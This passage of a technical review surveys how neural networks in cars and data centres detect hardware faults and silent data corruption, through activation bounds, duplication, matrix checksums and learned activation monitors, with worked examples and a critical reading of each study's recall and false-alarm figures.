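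These runs inject faults only into the sign bit and the eight exponent bits, so the SDC rates are about four times as high as in the detection experiment. The weight-fault rates come from only 500 fault configurations, each kept in place for 1,000 images, so a figure such as 8.7% has a margin of error of up to about 2.5 points.

Ranger handles neuron faults well but leaves most of the damage from weight faults in VGG-16. Chen and colleagues never tested weight faults because they assumed that error-correcting codes protect the memory. A corrupted weight can spoil a whole feature map (the grid of activations that one filter produces). Ranger then fills much of the map with the highest normal value, which probably affects later layers as a very strong feature would. Clipper removes the feature instead, and the network can often work without it.

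Chen and colleagues had also tried setting out-of-bounds values to zero, but rejected it because VGG-16 then gave wrong outputs for three of five inputs. The two results may not conflict. In a separate check, they found that normal values exceeded VGG-16's bounds in only 5 of 50,000 cases, and the five inputs may have been those cases. Setting a large but correct activation to zero destroys real information. In the 2021 experiments, no normal value crossed the bounds, so Clipper removed only values that a fault had corrupted.

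Two more elaborate methods did worse overall. One rescales the values in a feature map to fit within the bounds, and the other replaces the bad activations with an average over the healthy maps. With ten neuron faults in AlexNet, the SDC rate was 24.2% with rescaling and 16.4% with averaging.

Hoang and colleagues also tune Clipper's threshold, lowering it below the highest normal activation to the value that best preserves accuracy across a range of fault rates. They flipped random bits in AlexNet's weight memory while it classified small images. At a fault rate of 5 in 10 million bits, average accuracy was 69.4% with clipping and 51.2% without clipping, compared with 72.8% without faults.

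The SDC rates leave out the DUEs. With ten weight faults, infinite or undefined values appeared in 22% of VGG-16's inferences and 26% of AlexNet's, and the bounds did not reduce these rates. In the safety argument, such cases count as safe because the system can rerun the inference or use a fallback. But after a weight fault, a rerun helps only if the system reloads the model first.

### Dangerous and harmless confusions

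The last goal concerns severity. Geissler and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on MIOVision, a set of traffic-camera images with 11 classes, and tested it on 1,100 images that it classified correctly without faults. They sorted the classes into three groups: vulnerable road users (pedestrians and bicycles), other road users such as cars and buses, and background. They counted a fault as dangerous if it moved an object into a less vulnerable group, for example from pedestrian to car or from car to background. They counted all other misclassifications as harmless because these should lead to similar or more cautious driving.

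Without protection, a single weight fault in the sign or exponent bits changed 6.8% of the answers, with dangerous changes in 2.8% of all answers. A single neuron fault changed only 2.8%, but most of those changes were dangerous (2.2% of all answers). Weight faults mostly changed an object's predicted class to "car", the class with the most training images, while neuron faults mostly changed it to "background", which is always a dangerous mistake under this scheme.

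Clipper and Backflip reduced dangerous confusions to almost zero, and with every method the dangerous share of the remaining errors stayed about the same or fell. This supports the goal, but the severity scale is crude because it places motorcycles among the less vulnerable road users and rates a phantom pedestrian as harmless, even though sudden braking can cause a collision.

### Object detectors

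The 2021 argument covers only classifiers, but a car also needs to locate objects. The Intel group turned to object detectors the next year, starting with what counts as SDC when the output is a list of boxes. *Hardware faults that matter* (Qutub, Geissler and colleagues, 2022) counts an image as corrupted if the fault changes its number of false or missed objects.

Average precision, the usual accuracy score, can understate this damage. For the detector Faster R-CNN on street scenes, neuron faults changed the score by less than 0.1%, but 0.7% of the images were silently wrong, and in those images the detector lost an average of a third of its correct detections. For YOLOv3, the score overstated the damage because the detector reported large numbers of objects that weren't there in a few corrupted images.

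Qutub and colleagues also simulated permanent faults in YOLOv3 on a 126-frame video. A weight's top exponent bit being stuck at 1 had a 96% chance of causing ghost objects that persisted from frame to frame and covered more than 81% of the image on average. They didn't test a range check on these faults, but the values are probably large enough for one to catch.

*Global Clipper* (Syed, Paulitsch and colleagues, 2024) tested activation bounds on object detectors in about 3.3 million inferences. The existing methods, Ranger and Clipper, fell short on detectors built from transformers, which are networks whose "attention" layers let every part of the image influence every other part. Ranger and Clipper bound the activation functions, but much of the attention computation happens in linear layers with no bounded function after them. Global Clipper adds bounds to those linear layers.

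On the transformer DINO-DETR, this cut the share of faulty detections to nearly 0% for neuron faults and below about 3% for weight faults. The abstract gives 0% without distinguishing the two. The same method worked less well on Lite-DETR, a closely related network, so Syed and colleagues had to combine zeroing in the activation layers with Ranger's method in the linear layers. This reduced faulty detections from 4.5% to 0.5% for neuron faults. A restriction method that works on one network therefore has to be tested again on another, even a similar one. All these rates are for faults in the sign and exponent bits.

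### Small number formats and multiple faults

The assumption of eight exponent bits fails for the 8-bit integers that many accelerators use. *Statistical Modeling of Soft Error Influence on Neural Networks* (2022) shows that if the format represents activations between −bound and +bound, flipping the top bit changes a value by the size of the bound. With a range of −4 to 4, an activation of 0.5 becomes −3.5. As with the narrow fixed-point formats in the 2017 study, a check with the same limits as the format would never raise an alarm.

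Harmful flips still occur in 8-bit formats. In the PyTorchFI campaign with 8-bit activations, slightly under 1% of flips changed the top label. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (2021) reports that bit errors in 8-bit activations were hard to handle even after training that limits the size of the weights. Chen and colleagues expected Ranger to work with 8-bit numbers but tested only a 16-bit fixed-point format, in which the SDC rate fell from 15.11% to 0.93%. That format has 14 integer bits and can represent values in the thousands, so a flip can still produce an obvious outlier.

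Several faults at once are less of a problem for the bounds, at least when the faults are random. With two to five flips per run, Ranger reduced the average SDC rate of two classifiers from 47.55% to 0.87%. Extra random flips also give a detector more chances to catch a huge value. But real memory faults can be clustered. *RangeGuard* describes a defect in stacked GPU memory that corrupts 32 bits in one access, and proposes checking ranges in the memory itself. Each value gets a short label for its numerical interval, protected by an error-correcting code. If a value comes back in the wrong interval, the memory controller replaces it with a typical value from the right one.

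A check on minimum and maximum values also misses subtler changes in the activations. Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2023) acknowledge this in *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection* and monitor the whole distribution instead.

None of the Intel follow-ups tests whether the simulated faults represent real soft errors. They inject the same kinds of fault, in stored weights and finished layer outputs. Qutub and colleagues say they assume that a hardware fault will reach the weights or activations, with equal probability for each. An analysis of the NVDLA accelerator by He and colleagues gives a reason for caution, since corrupting a single activation matched the effect of faults in at most 38% of the accelerator's flip-flops.

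## Duplicated computation and checksums

A range check can't detect a wrong value that falls within the normal range. A system can compute the same result in two ways and compare the answers. This can reveal small errors as well as large ones, but it requires extra computation, and it fails if a fault makes both answers wrong in the same way.

### Running the whole network twice

The simplest form of duplication is to run the network twice on every input. Mahmoud, Hari and colleagues (2020) write in *HarDNN* that this can take up to twice the running time or power. Tesla does something similar in its self-driving computer, which has two identical chips with duplicated control logic and power supplies.

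A bit-by-bit comparison works only if two healthy runs agree exactly. Two runs on a GPU may differ because the order of additions can vary, which can change the rounding. Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, repeated 44 test operations on an NVIDIA T4 GPU and got identical bits every time, but warns that this holds only for that combination of GPU and software. Comparing only the top labels avoids the problem, but the system then has to wait for both runs to finish.

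### Duplicating only the vulnerable feature maps

HarDNN reduces the cost by duplicating only the feature maps in which an error is most likely to change the network's answer. For each map, Mahmoud and colleagues calculate

vulnerability = (share of the network's multiplications) × (chance that an error in the map changes the answer).

A map's share of the multiplications represents the chance that a fault strikes while the chip is computing that map. They estimate the other factor by injecting errors into the map. They then duplicate the filters that produce the most vulnerable maps. The system compares the two copies of each of these maps, if necessary while the next layer is running.

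Across the networks tested, 30% of the maps accounted for 76% of the changed answers on average. In SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, HarDNN could cover 90% of the errors with less than 30% more multiplications. Its selection may not achieve that coverage with the fewest possible extra multiplications. Suppose one map uses 2% of the multiplications and an error in it changes the answer 5% of the time, while another uses 0.5% and an error in it changes the answer 10% of the time. HarDNN picks the larger map first because its vulnerability is 0.1% rather than 0.05%, but the smaller one gives twice as much coverage per extra multiplication.

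Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the 90% figure, rather than measuring recall, by adding up the vulnerabilities of the duplicated maps and assuming that duplication catches every error in them. The ranking of the maps hardly changed between random values and single bit flips, but every injected fault corrupted only one activation. In the NVDLA accelerator, He and colleagues found that one flipped input bit can corrupt 16 neighbouring channels. If a map and its duplicate are among those channels, both contain the same error, so comparing them does not detect it.

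### A checksum for a matrix product

Most of the work in a neural network consists of multiplying matrices, and simple algebra allows a much cheaper check than a full repeat. Let A hold a layer's weights and B its inputs:

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], A·B = [[19, 22], [43, 50]].

The column sums of A are [4, 6]. Multiplying them by B gives

[4×5 + 6×7, 4×6 + 6×8] = [62, 72].

The column sums of the product must be the same, because adding the rows of A and then multiplying by B gives the same result as multiplying first and then adding the rows of the product. They are 19 + 43 = 62 and 22 + 50 = 72.

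Suppose a fault flips the bit worth 8 in the 43, which becomes 35. The first column then adds up to 54 instead of 62, so the check raises an alarm. If the fault also flips that bit in the 19, the 19 becomes 27 and the column adds up to 62 again, so the check misses both errors.

Row sums would catch this pair of errors. The row sums of B are [11, 15], and multiplying A by them gives [41, 93], but the rows of the corrupted product add up to 49 and 85. A weighted column sum would also catch them. If the second row counts double, the first column should give 19 + 2×43 = 105, but the corrupted column gives 97.

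When there is only one error, a weighted sum can also locate it. If only the 43 is corrupted, the plain sum is 8 too low and the weighted sum is 16 too low. The ratio is 2, so the error is in the second row, and adding 8 corrects it.

According to Khosla, Huang and Abraham introduced this method, called algorithm-based fault tolerance (ABFT), in 1984. It saves nothing on a 2 × 2 matrix, but it does on larger ones. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices takes a billion multiplications, and the column check adds only a million more, plus about two million additions. Another version needs even less computation because it compares a single number. In the example, [4, 6] times [11, 15] is 134, which equals the sum of all four entries of the product. *Arithmetic-Intensity-Guided Fault Tolerance for Neural Network Inference on GPUs* (2021) uses this kind of comparison to detect single faults in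 a layer's output.

### NVIDIA's convolution checksums

Convolution is linear, like a matrix product, so checksums work there too. Hari, Sullivan and colleagues at NVIDIA tested them with 8-bit integers in *Making Convolutions Resilient via Algorithm-Based Error Detection Techniques* (2020). Integer sums are exact unless they overflow, so any mismatch indicates an error. The researchers avoided overflow by using checksums of up to 64 bits.

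Their filter checksum corresponds to the column check above. Before deployment, they add a layer's filters together to make one extra filter. During inference, the extra filter's output at every position must equal the sum of the ordinary outputs at that position. Their combined checksum also adds up the inputs and compares a single number for the whole layer.

Hari and colleagues tested detection by flipping single bits in the second convolutional layer of ResNet-18. The combined check caught the faults in weights, inputs and outputs. The filter check caught faults in non-zero weights and in outputs, but none in inputs, because the extra filter reads the same corrupted input as the ordinary filters.

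This experiment set every weight and input to 1, so the output errors caused by a faulty input couldn't cancel each other as they can with real weights. Suppose an input becomes 4 too high after the system has computed its checksum, and two filters multiply it by 3 and −3. One output rises by 12 and the other falls by 12, so their total doesn't change and the checksum misses the fault.

They also tested the checks on a GPU in a particle beam. With the chip's internal error-correcting codes switched off, the combined check caught every corrupted convolution, while the filter check missed a few, apparently because of corrupted inputs. With the codes on, the combined check again caught every error, but errors were so rare that the uncertainty is large. They left out corruptions that seemed to have happened after the check finished.

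The combined check needs less than 1% more arithmetic, but Hari and colleagues estimate that it slows inference by 6–23%, mainly because the GPU has to read large tensors again. They couldn't build the check into NVIDIA's convolution library, which is closed source, so they timed the additional work separately and added it to the normal running time. The filter check can add more time. Adding eight filters to one layer could double its running time, probably because the work no longer fitted into the blocks that the GPU processes. In the network VGG-16, the enlarged convolutions took 42% longer to run, but only 2% and 10% longer in two versions from which other filters had been removed.

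Checksums don't protect activation functions or pooling. Hari and colleagues suggest duplicating these and the other remaining operations, which together make up less than 1.4% of the computation in ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. They recommend checksums for fully connected layers.

### FT-CNN: correcting errors as well

Zhao, Di and colleagues (2020), in *FT-CNN*, use weighted checksums to correct errors without repeating the layer. A check that needs little computation runs after every convolution, and if it finds a mismatch, the software tries corrections that need progressively more. *FT-CNN* assumes at most one fault per convolution, though that fault may corrupt all the outputs for one image or all the outputs of one filter.

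Their experiments simulated such faults by corrupting a random row or column of the output. On Intel processors, the protection added 4–8% to the running time of AlexNet, VGG-19, ResNet-18 and the object detector YOLOv2, whether or not faults were injected. Conventional matrix checksums added 28–61%. The experiments used batches of 64 images, but Hari and colleagues point out that safety-critical systems usually work with small batches, for which the overhead may differ.

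Zhao and colleagues measured running time and which method corrected each error. They base their claim that the low-overhead check detects all errors on algebra and the assumption of one fault per convolution, not on measured recall. A permanent fault could easily violate that assumption by corrupting outputs for many images and filters. The method protects convolutions and the constants added to them, but not pooling or fully connected layers.

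### Rounding and the choice of a threshold

Even a fault-free chip rarely produces identical floating-point sums when it adds the same numbers in a different order. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits calculates 100 + 0.4 as 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. The two results differ by 1, although no fault occurred.

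A checksum therefore needs a threshold below which it ignores differences. On this imaginary computer, a threshold under 1 would cause false alarms, while a threshold of 1 would miss an error of 0.5.

A classical rule sets the threshold from the number of products in each sum, K, and the relative rounding error of the format, u. It is valid only if K × u is at most 0.01. For K = 4,096, Khosla gives K × u as about 0.0005 in 32-bit floating point but 32 in the 16-bit format BF16, so the rule can't set a BF16 threshold.

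Khosla measured the rounding differences instead, in 20,000 fault-free products of random 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. He extrapolated from their distribution to set a threshold that should give one false alarm per million products. He then flipped bits in finished products and compared the sums row by row. The check caught 304 of 400 flips in exponent bits, or 76%, below the 90% target he had set before collecting data. It caught 155 of 200 sign flips and none of 600 samples with flips in the lowest mantissa bits.

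The size of the numbers explains these rates. For his matrices, the threshold is an error of about 13 in one row, and a typical output has a magnitude of about 21. The check catches a sign flip that turns 21 into −21, an error of 42, but misses one that turns 5 into −5, an error of 10. A flip in the lowest mantissa bits changes a number by about 3% at most, which is less than 1 for an output of 21.

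These percentages aren't recall, because there was no network whose answer could change. Most of the missed mantissa flips would probably be harmless. Catching the sign flips is an advantage over a range check, which normally can't detect that 21 has become −21.

An earlier version of Khosla's detector reduced each product to a single number, like the 134 above, and caught none of 1,800 samples with sign or mantissa flips. A single-number check that works well for integers can therefore work badly for BF16.

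The false alarm rate is also less certain than it looks. In a separate set of 2,000 fault-free products, the largest difference was slightly above the threshold. If the true rate were one in a million, only about one in 500 sets of that size would contain a false alarm. Even one in a million might be too high for a car, because a network that computes 100 matrix products per image at 30 images per second would raise a false alarm about every five and a half minutes.

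*V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) calculates a new threshold for each row from the mean, minimum and maximum of the matrices. In BF16, this threshold was 48 to 158 times as large as the actual rounding differences, compared with 160 to 4,200 times for an earlier statistical method. The paper reports that the check raised no false alarms and detected every flip in the top five exponent bits. Khosla's 76% also includes flips in the three lowest exponent bits, which change a number by a factor of only 2, 4 or 16, and this probably explains part of the gap. The check added an average of 12% to the running time on Huawei's Ascend chips.

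The timing of the check matters even more than the formula. Many accelerators sum products in 32-bit precision and round the result to 16 bits only at the end. Gao and colleagues found that checking before this rounding allows a threshold about 1,000 times smaller but requires changing the multiplication routine itself. Integer networks have a similar constraint. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) explains that an exact check on NVIDIA's H100 has to use the 32-bit integer sums, because converting them to other formats loses the exact error.

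Checksums did much worse on defective machines than on exponent flips. Khosla cites a 2025 study in which Ma and colleagues ran 32-bit checksums on 15 unhealthy production nodes. The checksums failed to flag the corruption on 14 of them. Ma and colleagues attribute this to errors so small relative to the matrices that they looked like rounding.

### Faults that both sides share

A comparison misses a fault that was already in the data both sides use. Suppose a bit flip changes the 3 in A to 11. If the system computes the column sums of A afterwards, it gets [12, 6] instead of [4, 6], and the expected column sums of the product become [102, 120]. The corrupted product has these same column sums, so it passes the check. Column sums stored before the fault would still give [62, 72], and the mismatch would reveal the fault. Computing weight checksums before deployment, as Hari and colleagues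 do, is therefore safer than recomputing them from memory that may already be corrupted.

Permanent faults cause a similar problem for repeated runs. *Reliability Assessment of Neural Networks in GPUs* (2022) models a permanent GPU fault as one that affects every instruction using the faulty module. If both runs send the same multiplications through that module, they get the same wrong answers.

A checksum has some protection here because it is computed from different numbers. Suppose a defective unit adds 8 to every output it computes. The first column of the example then adds up to 78 instead of 62. If the same unit also computes the checksum, it gets 70, so the two values still differ. But if the defect doubled every output, both values would be 124 and the check would pass.

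Running the copy on another chip removes this problem, but the chips may still share a cause of failure. If both load their weights from the same corrupted file, or one faulty camera connection feeds them both, they will produce the same wrong answer. An experiment that injects only transient activation faults can measure a recall near 100% for duplication without testing any of these cases.

### Several errors, and errors outside the check

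Two unrelated errors rarely cancel exactly, but errors from one fault can be closely related. If a fault flips the same bit in two integer outputs of a column, and that bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in each, the errors cancel half the time. In gate-level GPU simulations, Tung and colleagues found that single bit flips were a minority of the bit-flip corruptions and that the errors were structured rather than independent. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* reports that a single physical burst on the H100 can place several errors in the same row. A second, weighted checksum catches many of these patterns, but tests that flip only one bit don't measure how many.

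Checksums also fail in non-linear layers, where adding before the operation gives a different result from adding afterwards. For example, ReLU turns −3 and 5 into 0 and 5, which add up to 5, but applying ReLU to the sum of −3 and 5 gives 2. The system has to duplicate such a layer's computation to detect faults in it, and it needs a later check to detect faults that corrupt a stored result after its first check.

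The comparison can itself be faulty. A brief fault in the comparison usually causes at most a false alarm, and Hari and colleagues suspect that such faults explain a few alarms raised on correct outputs in their beam tests. A permanent fault that makes the comparison always report a match is more dangerous, because nobody notices it until another fault occurs. Occasionally feeding the comparison two different values would reveal the permanent fault.

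Software mistakes have the same effect. Khosla's analysis code initially treated infinite differences as "not above the threshold", even though they are the clearest sign of an error. For some groups of exponent flips, this lowered the measured detection rate by up to 14 percentage points.

### Alarms for faults that do no harm

An exact comparison flags any difference, whether or not it matters to the final answer. In the AlexNet experiment by Li and colleagues, where about 84% of faults never reached the last layer, only about 5.5% of those that did changed the ranking of the answers. They warn that duplication may therefore detect many errors that would have disappeared anyway. Applied to 100 faults that each corrupt a value, their figures give roughly these results for a full duplicate:

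| What the system compares | Alarms | Faults that change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Every intermediate value | 100 | about 1 |
| The last layer's values, bit by bit | up to 16 | about 1 |
| The top label | about 1 | about 1 |

Comparing only the top label gives the best precision, but it requires a complete second run and detects errors only at the end. Checking after each layer detects errors sooner and may allow the system to repeat just that layer.

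How much the extra alarms reduce availability depends on how the system responds to them. Suppose a soft error corrupts a value in each car's chip about once per million hours, and a million cars each drive for an hour a day. A check on every intermediate value then raises about one alarm a day across the fleet. If the car responds by repeating the layer, the fleet loses a fraction of a second per day. If it responds with an emergency stop, the fleet makes about 365 stops a year, and only about three of them prevent a wrong answer.

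A permanent fault can trigger alarms on image after image, and repeating the computation on the same unit doesn't help. The system has to move the work to other hardware, but when two chips produce different results, it can't tell which one is defective without a self-test or a third copy. If it has neither, it has to shut down both chips.

Designers can reduce alarms about harmless errors by raising the threshold, as ReaLM does for language models, or by duplicating only the vulnerable feature maps, as HarDNN does. Both methods also let some permanent faults go unnoticed for longer.

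## Monitors that learn normal activation patterns

Running a network twice can reveal wrong values that fall within the usual range, but it can double the computation. Some detectors look for these values in a single run, raising an alarm when the overall pattern of activations differs from a record of the network's normal activations. Designers often fit this alarm rule to examples, so the measured recall depends heavily on the faults and images they chose.

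### A companion network that reads feature maps

Schorn and colleagues proposed a detector of this kind in 2018. During each inference, it records the sum of each of the network's feature maps. A small second network is trained to detect errors from these sums. In simulations of bit flips in two networks, the detector achieved recall of up to 99.03% and precision of up to 97.29%. It added at most 2.67% to the computation.

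At that precision, about one alarm in 37 is false, but this holds only for the experiment's own mix of faulty and healthy runs.

Geissler and colleagues argue that recording every feature map takes considerable time in deep networks, which have so many, and that a person can't easily follow the companion network's decisions. Their 2023 monitor keeps the sums but replaces the rest of the method.

### Eleven markers per layer

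The monitor sorts the sums of a layer's feature maps and keeps 11 values: the minimum, the maximum, and every tenth percentile from the 10th to the 90th.

Suppose a layer has 11 feature maps with sums of 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100, so that the markers are the sums themselves. If a bit flip turns the largest sum into 10^30, only the top marker moves. If noise in the image adds 8 to every sum, all 11 markers move a little. The top marker becomes 108, which may be normal if that marker has reached 120 in healthy runs. But the middle marker becomes 58, and if it never exceeded 55 in those runs, the change is visible there.

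To get the healthy limits, Geissler and colleagues run the network without faults on 20% of the training images. They then convert each marker q into a score,

score = ½ × [1 + tanh((q − q_max) / |q_max|)],

where q_max is the highest value of that marker in the healthy runs. The score is 0.5 at the limit and approaches 1 far above it. In the example, the middle marker scores 0.53 after the noise, and the top marker scores 1 after the bit flip. A similar formula covers markers below their healthy minimum.

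A decision tree, a human-readable series of yes-or-no comparisons, uses the scores to classify each run. Geissler and colleagues fit the tree to labelled examples of healthy runs and of silent data corruption (SDC). Some of the SDC came from single bit flips in 32-bit floating-point weights or activations. The rest came from noise, blur or reduced contrast in the image, which the study also treats as faults.

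They tested three object detectors, each on two datasets, and the classifiers ResNet-50 and AlexNet. Recall for SDC of any origin was 98.0–99.4%, and precision was 96.1–97.6%. On one of the object detectors, replacing the tree with small neural networks lowered both precision and recall.

The full monitor for the object detector YOLOv3 uses 825 markers from 75 layers, but two to four markers from two or three layers were enough to keep at least 95% of the original precision and recall. The reduced monitor added 0.3–1.6% to the running time of the object detectors, but 10.7% for ResNet-50 and 53.8% for AlexNet, which do less computation per image. It was more than 10% faster than tracing every feature map, as Schorn's method does.

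The false alarm rate on healthy images is harder to find. The paper gives true negative rates of 99.6–99.8%, but separately for each fault class. The negatives for "blur", for instance, would normally include runs with noise or bit flips as well as healthy ones. The data contained about two faulty runs for every healthy one, which allows a rough estimate. If 200 of 300 runs were faulty and all 200 caused SDC, a recall of 98% would give 196 correct alarms, and a precision of 96% would mean about 8 false ones. That is about 8% of the 100 healthy runs, or more than two false alarms a second at 30 images per second.

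### Dr. DNA: comparing distributions with a healthy profile

Dr. DNA, presented at the ASPLOS conference in 2024, starts from a profile of fault-free runs. Several of its designers summarize the method in *Silent Data Corruptions in AI Systems* (Jiao, Lin and colleagues, 2024). After training, the operator picks random neurons in each layer and records a histogram of each one's activations over a set of images. The profile also includes a histogram for each whole layer and the layer's highest and lowest values.

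During inference, Dr. DNA reads the same neurons and combines three scores in a weighted sum:

- how rare each neuron's current value is in its own histogram;
- how far the layer's current distribution is from the profiled one;
- whether any value lies outside the recorded minimum and maximum.

The second score uses the earth mover's distance, the average amount by which values have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If one of 1,000 recorded values rises by 100, the distance is only 0.1, so the whole-layer comparison can easily miss the change. The individual histograms can still reveal it if a rise of 100 is large for that neuron.

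If the total exceeds the profiled scores by more than a set margin, Dr. DNA stops the inference and reports an error. The operator can choose the margin from experience or by injecting errors. The software can then clip the abnormal activations or replace them with values drawn at random from the healthy histograms.

The evaluation covered ten vision models, five datasets and four error models. The summary considers corrupted parameters, such as weights with flipped bits. It reports these averages:

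| Detector | Detection rate | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. DNA | 95% | 3% |
| Minimum and maximum only | 73% | 7% |
| Cosine similarity of activations | 20% | 39% |
| Earth mover's distance without individual neurons | 16% | 38% |

The last two detectors perform suspiciously badly. If "false positives" means the share of healthy runs that set off an alarm, random alarms in 38% of runs would catch 38% of the faults, more than twice as many as the distance-based detector. Beating these two is therefore weak evidence that a detector is good. The check on minimum and maximum is a more serious competitor, but its 73% recall is well below the 98.9% or more that Geissler and colleagues measured for such a check in 2021, with different networks and only single bit flips. As this gap illustrates, the fault model can affect recall as much as the detector does.

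In their abstract, Jiao and colleagues report an overhead of less than 1% of memory and 2.5% of running time. Their table gives up to 3% of running time with clipping and up to 18% with random replacement, and neither figure separates detection from repair.

### Reading the supply voltage instead

In *Concurrent Fault Detection for Binary Neural Network Accelerators via On-Chip Voltage Monitoring*, Meyers, Sadeghipour Roodsari and Tahoori (2026) monitor the chip's supply voltage instead of reading the activations. When a fault changes activations, different transistors switch, which changes how the voltage fluctuates. Small sensors on the chip measure these fluctuations 100 million times a second. This method suits binary networks because their weights and activations have only two possible values, which would make a range check useless.

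The detector divides the voltage trace of one inference into short windows and adds up the readings in each. Each window whose sum exceeds its threshold adds a weighted vote, and the detector marks the inference as faulty if the total is high enough. Meyers and colleagues fitted the thresholds and vote weights to 80,000 healthy traces and 80,000 traces from inferences with flipped network weights.

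The experiments used two networks for handwritten digits and one for traffic signs, running on FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user can reconfigure. The injected faults were much larger than a single soft error, which would flip one or a few weights. Each experiment flipped between 1% and 10% of all weights, and even 1% is more than 3,000 weights in the smaller digit network.

One inference is often not enough for a reliable decision, so the detector combines several. In one example from the paper, a single inference has a 95% chance of revealing a fault but also a 36% chance of a false alarm. Requiring 9 alarms in 11 inferences lowers the chance of a false alarm to

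55 × 0.36^9 × 0.64^2 + 11 × 0.36^10 × 0.64 + 0.36^11 ≈ 0.0026,

or about one in 390, and a fault still has a 98% chance of detection. The calculation assumes that the inferences are independent, which consecutive frames of a video are not. It also requires the fault to last, so a soft error that corrupts one activation in one frame would never collect nine alarms.

With this kind of accumulation, Meyers and colleagues report more than 99% coverage of flipped weights and no false alarms. The exception to this coverage was the traffic-sign network, where the detector couldn't find 1% of flipped weights in an acceptable time. Those flips lowered the network's accuracy by less than half a percentage point. At 30 images per second, detection took between 0.1 and 1.4 seconds. Coverage here is the share of all faulty cases that the detector caught, including those that changed no answer, so it differs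 from recall.

The test set's 10,000 healthy traces produced no false alarms. Because they make only about 900 separate groups of 11, this result supports only a false-alarm rate below about 0.3% per group, at 95% confidence.

The detector doesn't slow the accelerator. It uses about 0.1% of the FPGA's logic, and the four sensors use 3.9%, though one sensor would be enough in practice.

### Learning the injector's faults

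A detector trained on injected faults learns to recognise the kinds of fault the injector produces. Suppose most of the harmful faults in the training data are flips of the top exponent bit. A decision tree can then do very well with a single check, such as whether the top marker in a late layer scores above 0.99. It will pass a test on new faults from the same injector, because most of those are exponent flips too. But it will miss a defective multiplier that makes some activations moderately too large, and the test won't reveal this.

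The 2023 quantile monitor could have this problem. Random bit flips caused SDC in only about 1–3% of runs, so Geissler and colleagues added many runs with flips only in the three highest exponent bits. They split the data 2:1 between training and testing, with the same kinds of fault in both parts, and report no test on a kind of fault that was missing from the tree's training data. They also don't say whether all runs of the same image were kept in the same part.

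Reducing the number of markers can fit the monitor even more closely to the injector. Most of the networks still needed a marker in the last layers, because a monitor can't detect a fault that strikes after the last layer it reads. In the object detector SSD, most harmful faults struck earlier, so monitoring the last layers mattered less for the score. If a real defect mainly affected those layers, a monitor reduced in this way could miss nearly all the resulting errors.

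*ESupNNet* (Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso, 2026) trains a companion network that reads only the protected network's output scores, before the final ranking. In one example, a bit flip makes a network classify a handwritten 5 as a 7. A genuine 7 normally gets its lowest score for the digit 6, but here the score for 6 is among the highest. The companion network learns such relationships from runs with injected parameter flips, and the paper reports more than 90% accuracy in detecting single errors. That figure is for parameter faults, and a fault in the arithmetic could distort the scores differently.

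Meyers and colleagues fitted their detector only to flipped weights, then tested it on stuck-at faults injected into the outputs of neurons. It still reached more than 99% coverage with no false alarms, after 3–5 inferences on the convolutional digit network and up to 25 on the simpler one. On the traffic-sign network, it detected every stuck-at fault from a single inference, and combining three inferences removed the false alarms.

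This is the best evidence among these studies that a learned detector can recognise unfamiliar faults. But both kinds of fault persist from one inference to the next, and there were many of each. The number of inferences was also chosen using the test results, which an operator who doesn't know what fault to expect can't do.

Dr. DNA partly avoids the problem because its profile comes from healthy runs alone. But if the operator sets the margin by injecting errors, the margin depends on those errors. *TrainSDC* (2026), which monitors the training of language models rather than inference, chose its threshold from healthy steps only. It raised one false alarm in 1,628 further healthy steps. Its recall still depended on the injected fault. For the model Llama 3.2-1B, recall was 43% when a fault corrupted 10 values and 86% when it corrupted 100,000.

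A stricter test would leave whole groups of faults out of the fitting data. The designers could fit the detector to exponent flips and test it on sign flips, or fit it to faults in the first half of the network and test it on faults in the second half. Recall on each omitted group would show how quickly performance falls as faults become less like those used for fitting.

### Healthy chips and unusual images

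Activations also change when the camera image is unusual. *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* uses internal layer representations to find images that differ from the training data or that an attacker has manipulated. A hardware monitor that uses similar signals may therefore raise an alarm in fog or at dusk even when the chip is healthy.

Of the detectors described here, the quantile monitor has had the most relevant test. Its most common mistake was falsely reporting noise, and in the worst case, on ResNet-50, about a quarter of its noise alarms were wrong. It did better when it only had to distinguish memory faults from changes to the image, with precision above 95% averaged over the two categories. A car could use this distinction, for example by reloading the weights after a memory fault and slowing down in fog.

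However, the data used to fit the tree included noise, blur and low contrast, so the results don't show how it would handle snow, a dirty lens or a new camera. Jiao and colleagues give only one overall false positive rate for Dr. DNA, and Meyers and colleagues report no test on unfamiliar images. The training data for ESupNNet exclude every image that the fault-free network misclassifies. Such images may well produce unusual output scores, and an alarm on one would be a false positive for a hardware detector, because no hardware fault caused the wrong answer.

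False alarms from unusual images also come in long runs. Five minutes of fog at 30 images per second is 9,000 images. If the fog shifts the activations in all of them, a rule that requires 9 alarms in 11 inferences won't filter out the false alarms.

### One false alarm in 10,000 images

A camera running at 30 images per second produces 108,000 images an hour. A monitor that raises a false alarm on one healthy image in 10,000 would therefore raise about 11 false alarms an hour.

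Harmful faults are much rarer than false alarms. In the NVDLA simulations by He and colleagues, the object detector YOLO had a failure rate of 9.5 FIT, or one failure in about 105 million hours. The monitor would raise more than a billion false alarms in that time.

A data-centre record gives a higher fault rate. Jiao and colleagues report six SDC incidents in 54 days of training on a cluster of about 16,000 GPUs, or one per 3.5 million GPU-hours. At that rate, there would still be about 37 million false alarms for every real fault. The count includes only incidents that somebody noticed, so the true rate may be higher. Chatzopoulos, Karystinos and colleagues (2025) note in *Veritas* that no public data show how often large fleets produce corrupted program runs. Even if faults were a thousand times as frequent, there would be about 37,000 false alarms for every real fault.

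Just confirming a false alarm rate below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent healthy images without a single alarm, at 95% confidence.

Such a monitor can still be useful if each alarm only triggers a repeat of the inference, which would add about 0.01% to the computation. If the repeat also raises an alarm, the cause may be a corrupted weight, a permanent fault or an unusual image. The system could then run a stored image with known activations. An alarm on that image would suggest a hardware cause, though a permanent fault that affects only certain data might not trigger one.

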